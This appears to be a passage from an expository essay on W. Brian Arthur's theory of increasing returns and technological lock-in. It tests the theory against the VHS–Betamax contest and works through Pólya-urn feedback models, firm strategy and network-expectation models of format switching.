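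How much adopters lose from this depends on when they receive their payoffs. Under one reading, everyone's payoff rises as more people join, and B is the better choice for any group of more than about thirty. Liebowitz and Margolis report that Arthur intended a different reading, in which the number of earlier adoptions sets each adopter's payoff, which then never changes. This matches the 1983 model, where buyers keep the version of the technology available when they chose.

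On Arthur's reading, early adopters of B would sacrifice some of their own payoff for the benefit of later ones. If payoffs rise evenly between the columns of the table, the total payoff to a group of 61 people would be the same with either technology. Liebowitz and Margolis put the break-even point at fifty, which seems too low for these figures. With 100 adopters, the total payoff is 1,495 if they all choose A and 1,885, or 26 per cent more, if they all choose B. Those who come after the first thirty or so would gain enough from B to compensate the early adopters for choosing it, but they have no means of doing so in the model.

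This example shows that increasing returns can lead to a poor outcome even without small events, and the random walk shows that the outcome can be unpredictable. Readers who think the theory is that accidents regularly leave markets with bad technologies have usually combined these two separate results.

### What Arthur assumed

Arthur simplified both models by excluding three things that matter in many real markets. Nobody owns the technologies, so no firm can set a low price to attract early users or recruit partners. Arthur states that patentable techniques and trade secrets do not fit this assumption. Adopters cannot wait for a technology to improve, because their old equipment has failed and they need a replacement. They also have no reason to consider what later adopters will do, since later adoptions do not affect the version they have bought. They know exactly what return they would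 get from every version available at the time.

The buyer of a video recorder does not fit this description, though a mill owner whose last spinning machine has broken might roughly do so. Sony and JVC owned their formats and promoted them vigorously. A household could easily put off buying its first recorder, and most did so for years. Buyers who cared about films also had to consider which format other people would choose.

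Arthur treated these assumptions as a starting point. The 1983 paper ends with a list of open questions, including what happens when firms can manipulate the contest, when adopters can wait, and when payoffs depend on future choices. Liebowitz and Margolis later based much of their criticism on the same omissions, arguing that an owner of B could profit by paying people to adopt it early. Puffert replies that the theory was always about imperfect foresight, as Arrow observed in the foreword to Arthur's book. If adopters and suppliers both believe at first that A will keep giving higher payoffs, nobody sees a reason to subsidise B.

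Other changes to the model make less difference. Arthur finds the same general results with more than two technologies. He also finds them with unequal numbers of R-types and S-types, although the imbalance makes the random walk drift in one direction. If the number of adopters is limited, they may run out before either technology locks in.

In a more realistic version, every adopter has somewhat different preferences. As A's lead grows, more people prefer it, so the probability that the next adopter will choose it rises gradually instead of jumping when a whole group switches. Arthur analysed this case with urn processes, in which the odds of each choice depend on past choices. In another variation, adoption makes an improvement more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the timing of inventions is another source of chance.

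Lock-in is less certain if the two technologies improve at different rates. The lead A needs to convert S-types may then change as the market grows. If the required lead grows fast enough, A may never reach it, and both technologies can survive despite increasing returns.

### What this implies for history and forecasting

When one technology displaces another, historians tend to look for the qualities that made it superior. Arthur accepts this explanation for markets with constant or diminishing returns, where accidents average out. Under increasing returns, the explanation can confuse cause and effect, because the winning technology may have become superior through use. Arthur expects history to contain a "fossil record" of abandoned technologies that would have been as good as the winners, or better, with equal development.

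Arthur's main example is the steam car, which had been a serious rival to the petrol car and came in dozens of versions in 1904. He places the turning point in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than the steam cars. Ransom Olds and other large manufacturers switched to petrol, and their production increased its lead. As evidence that steam had more potential, Arthur cites a 1970 study for NASA by William Strack, which concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel.

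That is evidence that steam might have been competitive, but it hardly shows that petrol was a mistake. Strack estimated the performance of a possible design, whereas petrol engines had been in use for seventy years. The comparison also covers only weight and fuel, and drivers in the 1890s may have cared about other things.

Arthur thinks the most common form of lock-in needs no accident. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. Conditions then change, but by then users and their other equipment have adapted to it. One of his examples is FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. In the model, this corresponds to a run of R-types followed only by S-types. In the numerical example above, three R-types are enough to make every later S-type choose A, although B's starting payoff for S-types is 2.5 higher than A's.

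The theory also implies a limit to economic forecasting. Arthur imagines econometricians who know the dates of all future wars and earthquakes, every technological possibility, and the correct equations for supply and demand. Their models would still have to leave out some small events, and under increasing returns any of these might decide the outcome. He compares the problem to weather forecasting, where an eddy too small for the observation network to detect can grow until it makes the forecast wrong.

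Arthur defines small events as those outside the observer's knowledge, so "chance" in this theory includes anything the analyst's model leaves out, whether an accident such as a dog in the road or a company's deliberate decision. This makes the theory harder to test on real cases.

### Arthur's account of the video recorder market

Arthur opened *Positive Feedbacks in the Economy*, written for Scientific American in 1990, with the example of VHS and Beta. In his account, the two formats appeared at about the same time and sold at about the same price, so they began with roughly equal market shares. Those shares then fluctuated because of outside circumstances, luck and corporate manoeuvring. Video shops stocked more films in the format that more people owned, which drew more buyers to that format, and this feedback eventually gave VHS almost the whole market. Arthur held that nobody could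 have known at the outset which format would win, and that if Beta was technically superior, as some people claimed, the market had not reached the best outcome.

The production figures compiled by Cusumano and colleagues do not support Arthur's claim that the two formats started out equal. VHS arrived about eighteen months after Betamax, and Beta still made up 56 per cent of output in 1977. Arthur was more accurate about price. JVC's first recorder cost 19 per cent more than its Betamax rival, but by the following year American prices for the two formats were almost equal.

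The error about timing matters because it hides a difficulty for the simplest form of the theory, which is that Beta led early and still lost. Arthur's model allows this, because a technology can be ahead without having locked in. In the numerical example, A still loses one time in eight after getting two adopters ahead. Beta's head start was also tiny compared with the market that followed, so it may have been well short of the barrier. But nobody has independently measured where the barrier was, and without that measurement the theory can be made to fit almost any reversal.

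The size of the VHS lead is more informative. Suppose that half of all buyers preferred each format and that buyers arrived in random order, as in the model. Among the 1.47 million recorders made in 1978, chance would typically produce a difference of about 1,200 machines between the two formats. The VHS camp made 284,000 more than the Beta camp, a gap too large to be explained by the random timing of individual purchases. Something must have led many buyers to choose VHS, such as a difference between the products or the decision of a large brand like RCA to sell one format.

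Arthur's essay allows for this by mentioning corporate manoeuvring, although the 1983 model excludes it. No buyer could control RCA's decision, and an observer in 1975 could not have predicted it. But it was not a small event, and RCA had clear commercial reasons for it.

Beta's later decline does not match the two-type model either. In that model, the losing technology gains no more adopters once the market has locked in, but Beta lost share gradually from 1978 to 1984 while its output kept growing. This pattern is closer to the version in which every adopter has different preferences. It would also fit a market with little feedback in which VHS products and distribution improved faster than Beta's.

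Film rental, the source of feedback that Arthur describes, also came too late to give VHS its first lead. Arthur's claim that the result was hard to foresee is better supported. Cusumano and colleagues write that Sony's lead looked insurmountable in April 1975, and that VHS was by no means certain to win when it appeared. They accept that chance played some part and that, in theory, it might have been enough to produce the early lead, but they disagree with Arthur about whether it did. The uncertainty did not last long, since several American brands were already backing VHS in 1977.

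### From rejection to textbook example

Arthur worked on the theory with the Soviet mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, Austria. The first reactions were hostile. According to IIASA, a Harvard economist told him, "If you are right, capitalism can't work." The 1983 paper went through fourteen rewrites, and four leading journals rejected it over six years before the *Economic Journal* accepted it. Arthur recalls that economists then saw increasing returns as rare and esoteric.

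Opinion changed quickly after that. Arthur won the Schumpeter Prize in 1990. In *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, Arthur (1994) writes that he was surprised when the University of Michigan Press proposed a collection of his papers, because he had thought that only scholars close to retirement published such books. Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said that Sun had based its launch of the programming language Java on Arthur's ideas. IIASA also reports that Joel Klein, who led the American government's antitrust case against Microsoft in the 1990s, credited Arthur with influencing his view of high-technology markets.

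Some economists thought Arthur was receiving too much of the credit. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a reading list by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, includes "The Legend of Arthur", an essay by the economist Paul Krugman about what Arthur did and did not contribute. Arthur made only a limited claim to originality in the 1983 paper. He noted that there was already a vigorous literature on the possible equilibria under increasing returns, and cited Krugman's work as part of it. The paper added a way to study how a market arrives at one equilibrium instead of another.

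In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, a commentary on the 1989 article, Page is similarly measured about what Arthur achieved. Economists had generally reasoned that markets choose the best technology, and Arthur showed that this holds only under certain conditions. Page also separates path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions, which Liebowitz and Margolis treat as closely related. Arthur's model illustrates the difference because every contest starts with no adopters on either side, and the result depends on who arrives afterwards.

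Supporters of the theory disagree about how important inefficiency is to it. Puffert writes that market failure was never their main concern. *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), a hostile blog post, counters this by quoting Arthur's comment on the history of the QWERTY keyboard: "The correct question is whether economic markets can lock in to inferior outcomes." The objection has some merit, since the 1983 paper lists possible inefficiency first among its four properties. But Arthur's question is whether such outcomes can happen. A model is enough to answer that, while finding out how often they happen requires historical evidence.

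Arthur has also broadened his account of how a technology gets ahead. The 1989 article begins with "insignificant events" that may by chance give one technology an initial advantage, in a passage that the blog post *Path-Dependence, Increasing Returns, and Technological Competition* reproduces. On his website, Arthur now writes that a company or product may get ahead "by chance or clever strategy", and that the eventual winner may owe its dominance partly to chance. This fits the history of VHS more easily, because it leaves room for JVC's search for partners and Matsushita's investment in factories. It is also a weaker claim than that of the random-walk model, where only the chance order in which buyers arrive determines whether A or B wins.

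## How strong feedback must be for an early lead to be decisive

In Arthur's random-walk model, a technology's lead has no effect on later choices until it reaches a barrier, after which everyone chooses the leading technology. Feedback in real markets is probably more gradual, with each new user making the next person a little more likely to choose the same technology. The value of a head start then depends on how quickly those odds rise. Probability theorists study this with urn processes, in which each ball in an imaginary urn represents a user and each colour represents a technology.

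### Copying one earlier user

The simplest model of this feedback is the Pólya urn, which the mathematicians Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. In a market, each newcomer copies a randomly chosen existing user. A technology with two of the three existing users therefore has a 2/3 chance of getting the next adopter.

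Suppose technologies A and B begin with one user each, and each newcomer chooses a technology with probability equal to its current share of users. The chance that the first two newcomers both choose A is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both choose B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After 100 newcomers, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is still equally likely. As the market grows, A's share settles at a value that may be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, so positive feedback of this strength does not tip the market to either technology.

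If A starts with *a* users and B with *b*, A's final share follows a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. *A Diagnostic for Lock-in* (Kattuman and Lewis, 2007) applies this result to competing products. When A starts with two users and B with one, the density at a share *x* is 2*x*. The area under that line from 1/2 to 1 is 3/4, so A finishes ahead 75 per cent of the time. With 20 and 10 users, A finishes ahead about 97 per cent of the time. With 200 and 100, B finishes ahead only about three times in a billion.

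A head start of a given proportion is safer in a larger market because each new adopter changes the shares less. If a market starts with one user on each side, the first newcomer moves A's share from 50 per cent to either 67 or 33 per cent, while the thousandth moves it by about a twentieth of a percentage point. Early chance events therefore affect the final share more than later ones, even though the rule for choosing never changes. In this urn, the first *n* newcomers account for a fraction *n*/(*n* + 2) of the variance in the final share, so the first two account for half of it, the first ten for five sixths, and everyone after the hundredth for only about 2 per cent.

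The security of an early lead depends more on the number of independent decisions behind it than on the number of users. Suppose newcomers arrive in groups of ten and everyone in a group makes the same choice. A lead of 20 users to 10 is then no more secure than a lead of 2 to 1 among individuals, and the leading technology's chance of being ahead in the end drops from 97 to 75 per cent. A large retailer or manufacturer that chooses a format for all its customers has this effect on a market.

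Kattuman and Lewis use such groups when they apply the urn to video recorders, treating each year's growth as a single block that goes to one format or the other. They then calculate each format's chance of ending up with at least 95 per cent of the market. As of 1977, they put Beta's chance at up to 13 per cent and VHS's at about 2 per cent. By 1979, Beta's had fallen almost to zero. These figures probably exaggerate the role of luck, because a year's buyers did not all follow one random draw. Sidorova (2018), in *Time-Dependent Balls and Bins Model with Positive Feedback*, shows how much depends on treating newcomers as a block. Even in the Pólya urn, one side can end up with practically everything if all the newcomers in a batch make the same choice and the batches grow fast enough, but this never happens if they choose independently, however fast the batches grow.

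### Three strengths of feedback

In a generalised Pólya urn, the probability that the next person adopts a technology is proportional to some function f(*n*) of its number of existing users, *n*. The usual choice is f(*n*) = *n*^*p*, where *p* measures the strength of feedback. If A has twice as many users as B, the odds that the next person chooses A are 1 to 1 when *p* is 0, 1.4 to 1 when *p* is 1/2, 2 to 1 when *p* is 1 (the Pólya urn), and 4 to 1 when *p* is 2.

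*Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* (Oliveira and Spencer, 2018) describes the three possible outcomes for two equally attractive technologies. The sums in the table are over all positive whole numbers *n*.

| Outcome | Condition on f | Range of *p* | Long-run shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting leader | Sum of 1/f(*n*)² is infinite | 1/2 or less | Both approach 50% |
| A lasting leader without monopoly | Sum of 1/f(*n*)² is finite, but sum of 1/f(*n*) is infinite | Above 1/2, up to 1 | Both approach 50% if *p* is below 1; random if *p* is 1 |
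| Monopoly | Sum of 1/f(*n*) is finite | Above 1 | One approaches 100% |

Monopoly here means that after some point, every new adopter chooses the same technology. The starting numbers affect which technology wins, but not which of the three outcomes occurs.

A proof that mathematicians attribute to Herman Rubin explains where the sums come from. It gives each technology its own random clock, which rings whenever the technology gains a user. When a technology has *n* users, the time until its next ring is random and averages 1/f(*n*). The two clocks run independently, but the order in which they ring has exactly the same probabilities as the order of adoptions in the urn.

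If the average waits add up to a finite total, a technology's growth accelerates so much that it would gain infinitely many users in a finite time. One of the two technologies gets there first, while the other still has finitely many users and never gains more. When *p* is 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. When *p* is 1, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so both technologies keep gaining users for ever.

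The squares matter because they measure the random variation in the waits. If the variances of all the waits have a finite sum, the gap between the times at which A and B reach their *n*th user eventually settles at a fixed value, and whichever technology is ahead stays ahead. If the sum is infinite, the gap keeps changing sign and the lead keeps switching between A and B. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (Iyer, 2024) proves that the same two sums still determine which kind of outcome occurs when the feedback function itself is random.

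A technology can take a permanent lead and still end up with practically the same market share as its rival. If *p* is 0.75, one technology eventually leads for good and its lead in users keeps growing, but its lead in market share halves every time the market becomes 16 times larger. A head start has a lasting effect on shares only when *p* is at least 1.

### How firmly a majority holds

Stronger feedback makes an early lead more likely to last. Raising *p* from 1 to 2 increases the chance that a 2-to-1 lead survives from 75 to 88 per cent, and the chance that a 20-to-10 lead survives from 97 to about 99.9 per cent.

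In a large market with *p* above 1, even a narrow majority is very secure. According to Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, a technology with 52 per cent of a large number of users will almost certainly never fall to 51 per cent. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, quote an earlier result that the lead sufficient to make monopoly very likely grows only with the square root of the market's size. With a million users and *p* equal to 2, a technology that is about 1,150 users ahead, or 50.06 per cent to 49.94 per cent, has a 98 per cent chance of becoming the monopolist.

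Comebacks are correspondingly rare. Oliveira and Spencer prove that if a technology has a fixed minority share, its chance of ever taking a lasting lead shrinks exponentially as the market grows. They also find that when a comeback does occur, the technology's share climbs close to a predictable curve, through a long run of moderate luck rather than one sudden jump. *Large deviations for Generalized Polya Urns with non–binary increments* (Franchini, 2025) extends the theory of these rare events to urns in which a single step can have more than two results.

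The majority itself may take a long time to appear. Suppose two technologies begin with a few users each. Oliveira shows that the chance that the eventual loser still has, say, 40 per cent of the market after *n* adoptions falls only in proportion to *n*^(1−*p*). For this chance to halve, the market must double if *p* is 2, grow fourfold if *p* is 1.5, and grow about a thousandfold if *p* is 1.1. A market heading for monopoly can therefore look evenly balanced for years.

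For the same reason, the loser may sell a lot before its sales stop. Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024) extend this result to any number of rivals, each with its own strength of feedback, in *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*. They find that among the losers, those with weaker feedback are more likely to have gained very many users. A technology with strong feedback that reaches a large size will usually go on to win, so if it loses, it has probably stalled early.

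The VHS comeback is hard to explain as luck among individual buyers. By the end of 1976 the Beta camp had made 195,000 recorders and the VHS camp 110,000, giving Beta a lead of 85,000. In an urn with *p* equal to 2 and two equally good formats, a lead of about 640 machines would have given Beta a 98 per cent chance of winning. Even with the weaker feedback of the Pólya urn, Beta would have been practically certain to stay ahead.

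Beta's early lead was less secure if buyers followed a few large companies. RCA's first agreement with Matsushita was for about 50,000 recorders. If every decision in the Pólya urn had covered that many machines, Beta would have stayed ahead only 77 per cent of the time. But RCA wanted a longer recording time, so its choice was not random, and one format may have been better for its purposes.

### When one technology is better

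Suppose that B is 10 per cent more attractive than A, in the sense that at equal numbers of users the odds of choosing B are 1.1 to 1. Gottfried and Grosskinsky give formulas for the long-run result, which depends heavily on *p*:

| *p* | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| 0 | B gets 52% of the market |
| 0.5 | B gets 55% |
| 0.9 | B gets 72% |
| 1 | B's share approaches 100%, whatever the starting shares |
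| 1.1 | A wins if it starts with more than 72% |
| 1.5 | A wins if it starts with more than 55% |
| 2 | A wins if it starts with more than 52% |

The last three rows apply to markets that are already large, where luck has little influence. In a small market either technology can win.

Feedback too weak to cause monopoly helps the better technology by amplifying a small advantage in quality. As *p* rises above 1, feedback increasingly protects whichever technology is ahead. With *p* at 1.1, B can recover from a share of 30 per cent, but with *p* at 2 it needs almost half the market. If the odds rise exponentially with the number of users, a constant advantage of this kind has no influence in a large market, and the technology with more users wins.

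When *p* equals 1, B eventually wins, but very slowly. A's users must increase ten-billion-fold before the ratio of B's users to A's increases tenfold. No market grows that much, so in practice A could keep most of its head start.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky also examine what happens very close to *p* = 1, using equally attractive technologies and the function f(*n*) = *n*(log *n*)^*c*. If *c* is negative, the shares become equal, and if *c* is zero, the model is the Pólya urn. If *c* is above 0 but no greater than 1, the result is what they call a weak monopoly, in which one technology's share approaches 100 per cent but the others keep gaining a few users for ever. The losers stop gaining users only when *c* exceeds 1.

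So any feedback even slightly stronger than in the Pólya urn eventually leads to dominance, but the difference would be almost impossible to detect in sales figures. If A has two million users and B has one million, the odds that the next person chooses A are 2 to 1 in the Pólya urn and 2.1 to 1 when *c* is 1.

In theory, the Pólya urn allows smaller firms to persist alongside a dominant one only if the feedback is exactly linear and no product is better than another. This weakens one argument for using it to describe real markets. Kattuman and Lewis prefer it to Arthur's version because markets with one dominant firm and several smaller ones seem more common than monopolies. A different kind of urn produces lasting minorities without requiring such a coincidence.

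### Tipping points in a more general urn

In the general version, a new adopter chooses A with probability F(*x*) when A's share is *x*, and F can be almost any function. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), a review of the model, three groups discovered it independently in the early 1980s. One group, Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, used it to extend Arthur's theory to people with many different preferences.

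When the market has N users, the next adoption changes A's share by (F(*x*) − *x*)/(N + 1) on average. If F(*x*) is greater than *x*, A attracts a larger share of newcomers than it has of existing users, so its share tends to rise. If F(*x*) is smaller than *x*, A's share tends to fall. The share can settle only where F(*x*) = *x*.

Some of these points are unstable because a small rise in A's share increases F(*x*) by more than the rise itself, so the share moves further away instead of returning. Gottfried and Grosskinsky report that, under mild conditions, the share has a positive chance of settling at each stable point and no chance of settling at an unstable one. Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski accordingly divide the possible end states into attainable and unattainable ones in *Nonlinear Adaptive Processes of Growth with General Increments*. With f(*n*) = *n*^*p* and *p* above 1, for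 example, the stable points are shares of 0 and 100 per cent, and the point at 50 per cent is unstable. Sidorova finds that one technology still comes to dominate in this case if newcomers arrive in ever larger batches.

A convenient choice for F is

F(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(2*x* − 1) − h)).

Here 2*x* − 1 is A's lead in market share, β is the strength of feedback, and h is A's advantage in merit. When the shares are equal, half of newcomers choose A if h is 0, and 55 per cent do if h is 0.2. Under this rule, some newcomers choose the less popular technology however large the lead, so neither share reaches 100 per cent.

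When the two technologies have equal shares and equal merit, a rise of one percentage point in A's share raises its chance of getting the next adopter by β/2 points. If β is less than 2, the chance rises by less than the share, and the market returns to an even split. If β is more than 2, the chance rises by more than the share, so the even split becomes unstable and a stable point appears on each side of it. Such a change in the number or stability of possible outcomes is called a bifurcation.

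| β | A's stable shares if h = 0 | A's stable shares if h = 0.2 | Share A must exceed to win if h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | None |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | None |
| 2 | 50% | 81% | None |
| 3 | 7% or 93% | 10% or 95% | 40% |
| 4 | 2% or 98% | 3% or 98% | 45% |

With β at 3 and equal merit, whichever technology has more than half of a large market ends up with about 93 per cent. If A is better by h = 0.2, its critical mass falls from 50 to about 40 per cent, but it still loses if it starts below that. In a market with only a few dozen users, chance could move A across that threshold in either direction. With hundreds of thousands of independent buyers, chance could do this only if A started extremely close to the threshold.

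A large enough advantage for A removes the threshold, so B loses however large its head start. With β at 3, this happens when h exceeds about 0.42, the value at which about 60 per cent of newcomers would choose A if shares were equal.

VHS had 36 per cent of the recorders made by the end of 1976. With β at 3 and equal merit, its share would have declined towards 7 per cent. It would have needed an h of ln(0.36/0.64) + 3 × 0.28, or about 0.26, to be exactly on the threshold. For VHS to win, about 57 in every 100 buyers would have had to prefer it when the two formats had equal shares.

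The value of 3 is illustrative and does not come from data on video recorders. The required preference would be about 53 per cent if β were 2.5 and 63 per cent if it were 4. If β were 2 or less, VHS would have recovered to an equal share without any advantage. These figures suggest that a moderate advantage could have overcome Beta's head start, but they do not show what the advantage was. The term h includes everything apart from market share that attracts buyers to a format, such as a longer playing time, a lower price or more shops selling it.

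### Why a market does not simply tip back

Once feedback is strong enough to create two stable points, a temporary change can have a permanent effect. Suppose β is 3, the technologies are equally good, and A's share is stuck at 7 per cent. As A's makers gradually improve it, its share rises to 10 per cent when h reaches 0.2 and to 21 per cent when h approaches 0.42. Just above that value, the lower stable point disappears and A's share climbs to about 96 per cent.

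If B's makers now copy the improvements and h returns to zero, A's share falls only to 93 per cent. A market that has tipped does not return when the cause of the tipping disappears, an effect called hysteresis. To win the market back, B would need its own advantage of more than 0.42. When h is between −0.42 and 0.42, A's long-run share depends on which technology was ahead before as well as on their merits.

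The advantage a challenger needs rises quickly with the strength of feedback (β). To be sure of displacing an established rival, the challenger needs an advantage large enough that it would attract 54 per cent of newcomers if shares were equal when β is 2.5, 60 per cent when β is 3, and 74 per cent when β is 4. If β is below 2, there is no hysteresis. With β at 1, an advantage (h) of 0.2 raises A's share from 50 to 60 per cent, and the share returns to 50 per cent once the advantage is gone.

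Even a sufficient advantage takes time to work, because shares in an urn model are based on all past adoptions. For A to rise from 7 to 50 per cent, total adoptions must grow by 86 per cent even if every newcomer chooses A. Young markets can grow that much very quickly. During 1977 the number of Beta and VHS recorders ever made rose from 305,000 to almost 1.07 million. In 1988 it rose by only 23 per cent, so a new format that took every sale that year would still have had less than a fifth of the total at the end of the year. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the model still counts old machines that people have thrown away.

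## The view that firms' strategy decides which technology wins

Urn models can show how large an advantage VHS needed to overcome Beta's head start, but not where that advantage came from. Cusumano and colleagues argue that the firms behind VHS created it. They accept that chance might have been enough, but they think the firms' deliberate moves between 1975 and 1977 explain both the early lead and the outcome.

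### How the VHS firms built a lead

JVC began recruiting partners while VHS was still a prototype, whereas Sony's machine was almost finished when it began. JVC's managers were deliberately modest, asking firms to support "the best system we are all working on" rather than VHS by name. Matsushita's comments on the prototype helped JVC finish it sooner. JVC also designed VHS with fewer parts and assembly steps than Betamax. This appealed to companies that wanted to build their own recorders, because they were apparently unsure they could mass-produce Sony's design.

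JVC also supplied finished machines to companies that were not ready to make their own. Cusumano and colleagues point out that it did this even though Hitachi's order took up a large part of JVC's small output. Sony could have supplied other companies more easily, but it refused to.

Matsushita then invested in capacity before there was demand for it. It had once run a plant where 1,200 workers could make 10,000 cartridge recorders a month, so it knew what problems to expect. It needed six months to prepare to make 10,000 of RCA's four-hour machines a month, while JVC took a year to reach the same level. Between 1977 and 1978, Sony's share of world production of Beta and VHS recorders fell from 51 to 28 per cent, and Matsushita's rose from 27 to 36 per cent.

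Film rental plays only a minor part in this account. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won in the long run without it. Nobody can test this directly, but VHS already led before film rental became common, which supports their view. They think rental hastened Beta's defeat and kept it from surviving as a second format, perhaps for people who wanted high-quality recordings of broadcasts.

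Positive feedback operated before then, though more among companies than households. When General Electric and other American brands followed RCA, they were choosing the format they expected to prevail. The strategic explanation therefore depends on positive feedback as much as Arthur's does.

### What the firms could have foreseen

A strategy explains an outcome only if the people who chose it had some idea of what it would achieve. Several of the important moves meet this condition. Sony knew that it needed partners. RCA and Matsushita both objected to the one-hour recording time in 1974, before the Betamax went on sale. The value of Matsushita's support was also obvious, because the company usually waited for Sony or JVC to launch a product, then sold a cheaper version through its enormous sales network six to twelve months later.

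Habit and circumstance explain other moves better. Sony had built its name on products that nobody else had, from Japan's first audio tape recorder in 1950 to the Trinitron television, and it disliked sharing the benefits with other brands. This approach had worked for two decades. JVC was much smaller and had little choice but to be accommodating. Cusumano and colleagues conclude that each firm's actions made sense in context. If so, JVC succeeded less through superior judgement than because its weak starting position forced it to behave in a way that happened to suit this contest.

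VHS was also lucky. JVC had chosen a large cassette to allow two hours of recording and had not planned for four. Four-hour recording, one of the format's most useful features, came from RCA's request for a machine that could record a football game. The request apparently astonished Matsushita's executives, and JVC disliked the slower tape speed that made the longer recording possible. The market also grew faster than almost anyone expected, and Cusumano and colleagues suggest that slower growth might have given Sony time to recover from its early mistakes.

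Much of the evidence comes from people who already knew who had won, and managers at a winning firm may remember luck as planning. Akio Morita was also judging in hindsight when he admitted that Sony "didn't put enough effort into making a family" (quoted by NYU Stern). One contest cannot show that JVC's methods usually work, especially when Sony's had succeeded so often before.

### Whether one executive's decision is a small event

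Matsushita's choice of format probably mattered more than any other firm's. If the company had used its 1978 capacity to make Beta recorders, the Beta firms could have made about six times as many recorders as the VHS firms, rather than about half as many. Its founder was displeased that Sony had not consulted him, and his displeasure could conceivably have decided the contest.

Matsushita's executives had strategic reasons for their decision, but an observer in 1975 could not have known what they would decide. The decision therefore also counts as chance, or a "small event" in Arthur's sense.

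Matsushita had reasons to prefer VHS besides its founder's feelings. It owned most of JVC, doubted that an hour's recording was enough, and had spent more than a year studying how to manufacture the VHS machine. These reasons would probably have led it to VHS even if some of the meetings had gone differently. Without them, an earlier visit from Morita might have changed the outcome, and Arthur's account would be close to the truth. But they were not overwhelming, because Matsushita had its own format on sale and was still talking to Sony in the spring of 1976.

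### How expectations can make a firm dominant

Partners and factories may also have helped VHS by changing people's expectations. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, showed that expectations alone can decide which firm dominates a market. In their model, buyers first form beliefs about how many customers each firm will have. The firms take these beliefs as given and decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until everything sells. The result is an equilibrium only if the buyers' beliefs are correct.

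Buyers differ in how much they value the product itself, but all of them would pay the same extra amount, v(*y*), for a network with *y* users. If two firms sell incompatible products that are otherwise identical, and production costs nothing, the price that firm *i* can charge is

p*i* = A + v(*yi*) − *z*,

where A is the most that any buyer would pay for the product without a network, *yi* is the number of customers that buyers expect the firm to have, and *z* is the two firms' total sales.

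Suppose A is 12 and v(*y*) is 5√*y*. If buyers expect each firm to have 9 customers, each can charge 12 + 15 − 18 = 9 and does best by selling 9 units. If buyers expect firm 1 to have 16 customers and firm 2 none, firm 1 can charge 12 + 20 − 16 = 16 and does best by selling 16. Firm 2 could then sell only at a price of 12 + 0 − 16 = −4, so it stays out. The firms' positions could also be reversed. There are two more equilibria in which one firm has about 15 customers and the other about 1. Costs, tastes and products are the same in all five equilibria.

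The model shows why firms try to influence expectations, though it does not explain where expectations come from. A good reputation should help, and in 1975 Sony's was much better than JVC's. A long list of partners can also help, and NYU Stern credits the VHS alliance with reassuring buyers. By 1985 expectations were clearly hurting Betamax. NYU Stern quotes a *Fortune* article from that year reporting that customers were flocking to VHS because they worried that film distributors might abandon Betamax.

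Expectations can also hurt a dominant firm. Buyers know that a monopolist will charge a high price, so they expect few people to join its network and are willing to pay less. Katz and Shapiro find that a monopolist can earn less than it would as one of two equal competitors. It would earn more if buyers believed its promise to sell more, but they have no reason to believe it.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the field, lists several ways for a technology's owner to convince early buyers that its network will grow. One is to let other firms make the product, so that competition keeps the price down. JVC's licences may have helped convince buyers in this way, whether or not JVC intended it.

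### Why users who would all gain may not switch

Expectations can also keep users with a technology they would all like to leave. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this problem in a 1985 article, which the survey by Farrell and Klemperer explains. Suppose that an old format is worth 10 to each of two people when both use it, and a new format would be worth 12 to each if both switched. Someone left alone would get only 5 from the old format or 2 from the new one. If they must decide at the same time, each will switch only if they expect the other to switch too, so both may switch or both may stay.

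The problem disappears if the two users decide in turn and know each other's payoffs. Once the first has switched, the second gets 12 by following or 5 by staying, so it follows. The first user can foresee this and switches. In theory the same reasoning works for any number of users. But with many of them, the first must rely on a long chain of guesses about what each later user will expect the others to do, and Farrell and Klemperer doubt that people would trust it. A large user, such as RCA in the United States, can start a switch more easily because its move changes everyone else's payoffs so much that they may follow without any such reasoning.

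Uncertainty about the other user's preferences brings the problem back. If the first user thinks the second will follow with probability *q*, the expected payoff from switching is 12*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is more than 10 only if *q* is above 0.8. Two users who both want the new format may therefore keep the old one because neither is sure enough that the other will follow. Farrell and Saloner later compared such users to penguins that want to dive for fish but worry that the first one in is most likely to meet a predator.

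Even full information may not be enough if users can't control exactly when they switch. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model of this by Ostrovsky and Schwarz. Suppose that the payoffs above are daily and that both users aim to switch on the same date, so each is equally likely to go first by accident. A user who delays slightly gains 10 − 2 = 8 per day of waiting if they would have gone first, and loses 12 − 5 = 7 per day if they would have gone second. Since the gain is larger, each wants to aim for a slightly later date than the other, and they never agree on one.

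Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, consider a market that new users join over time. When a better format appears, the first people to choose it have few others to share it with until more arrive. Because these early adopters bear most of the disadvantage of switching, the new format may fail even if a switch would be worthwhile overall. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. They also identify the opposite problem, excess momentum, where newcomers adopt a new format too readily because they ignore the loss to existing users, whose network stops growing. A large installed base alone therefore does not show that a market is wrongly stuck.

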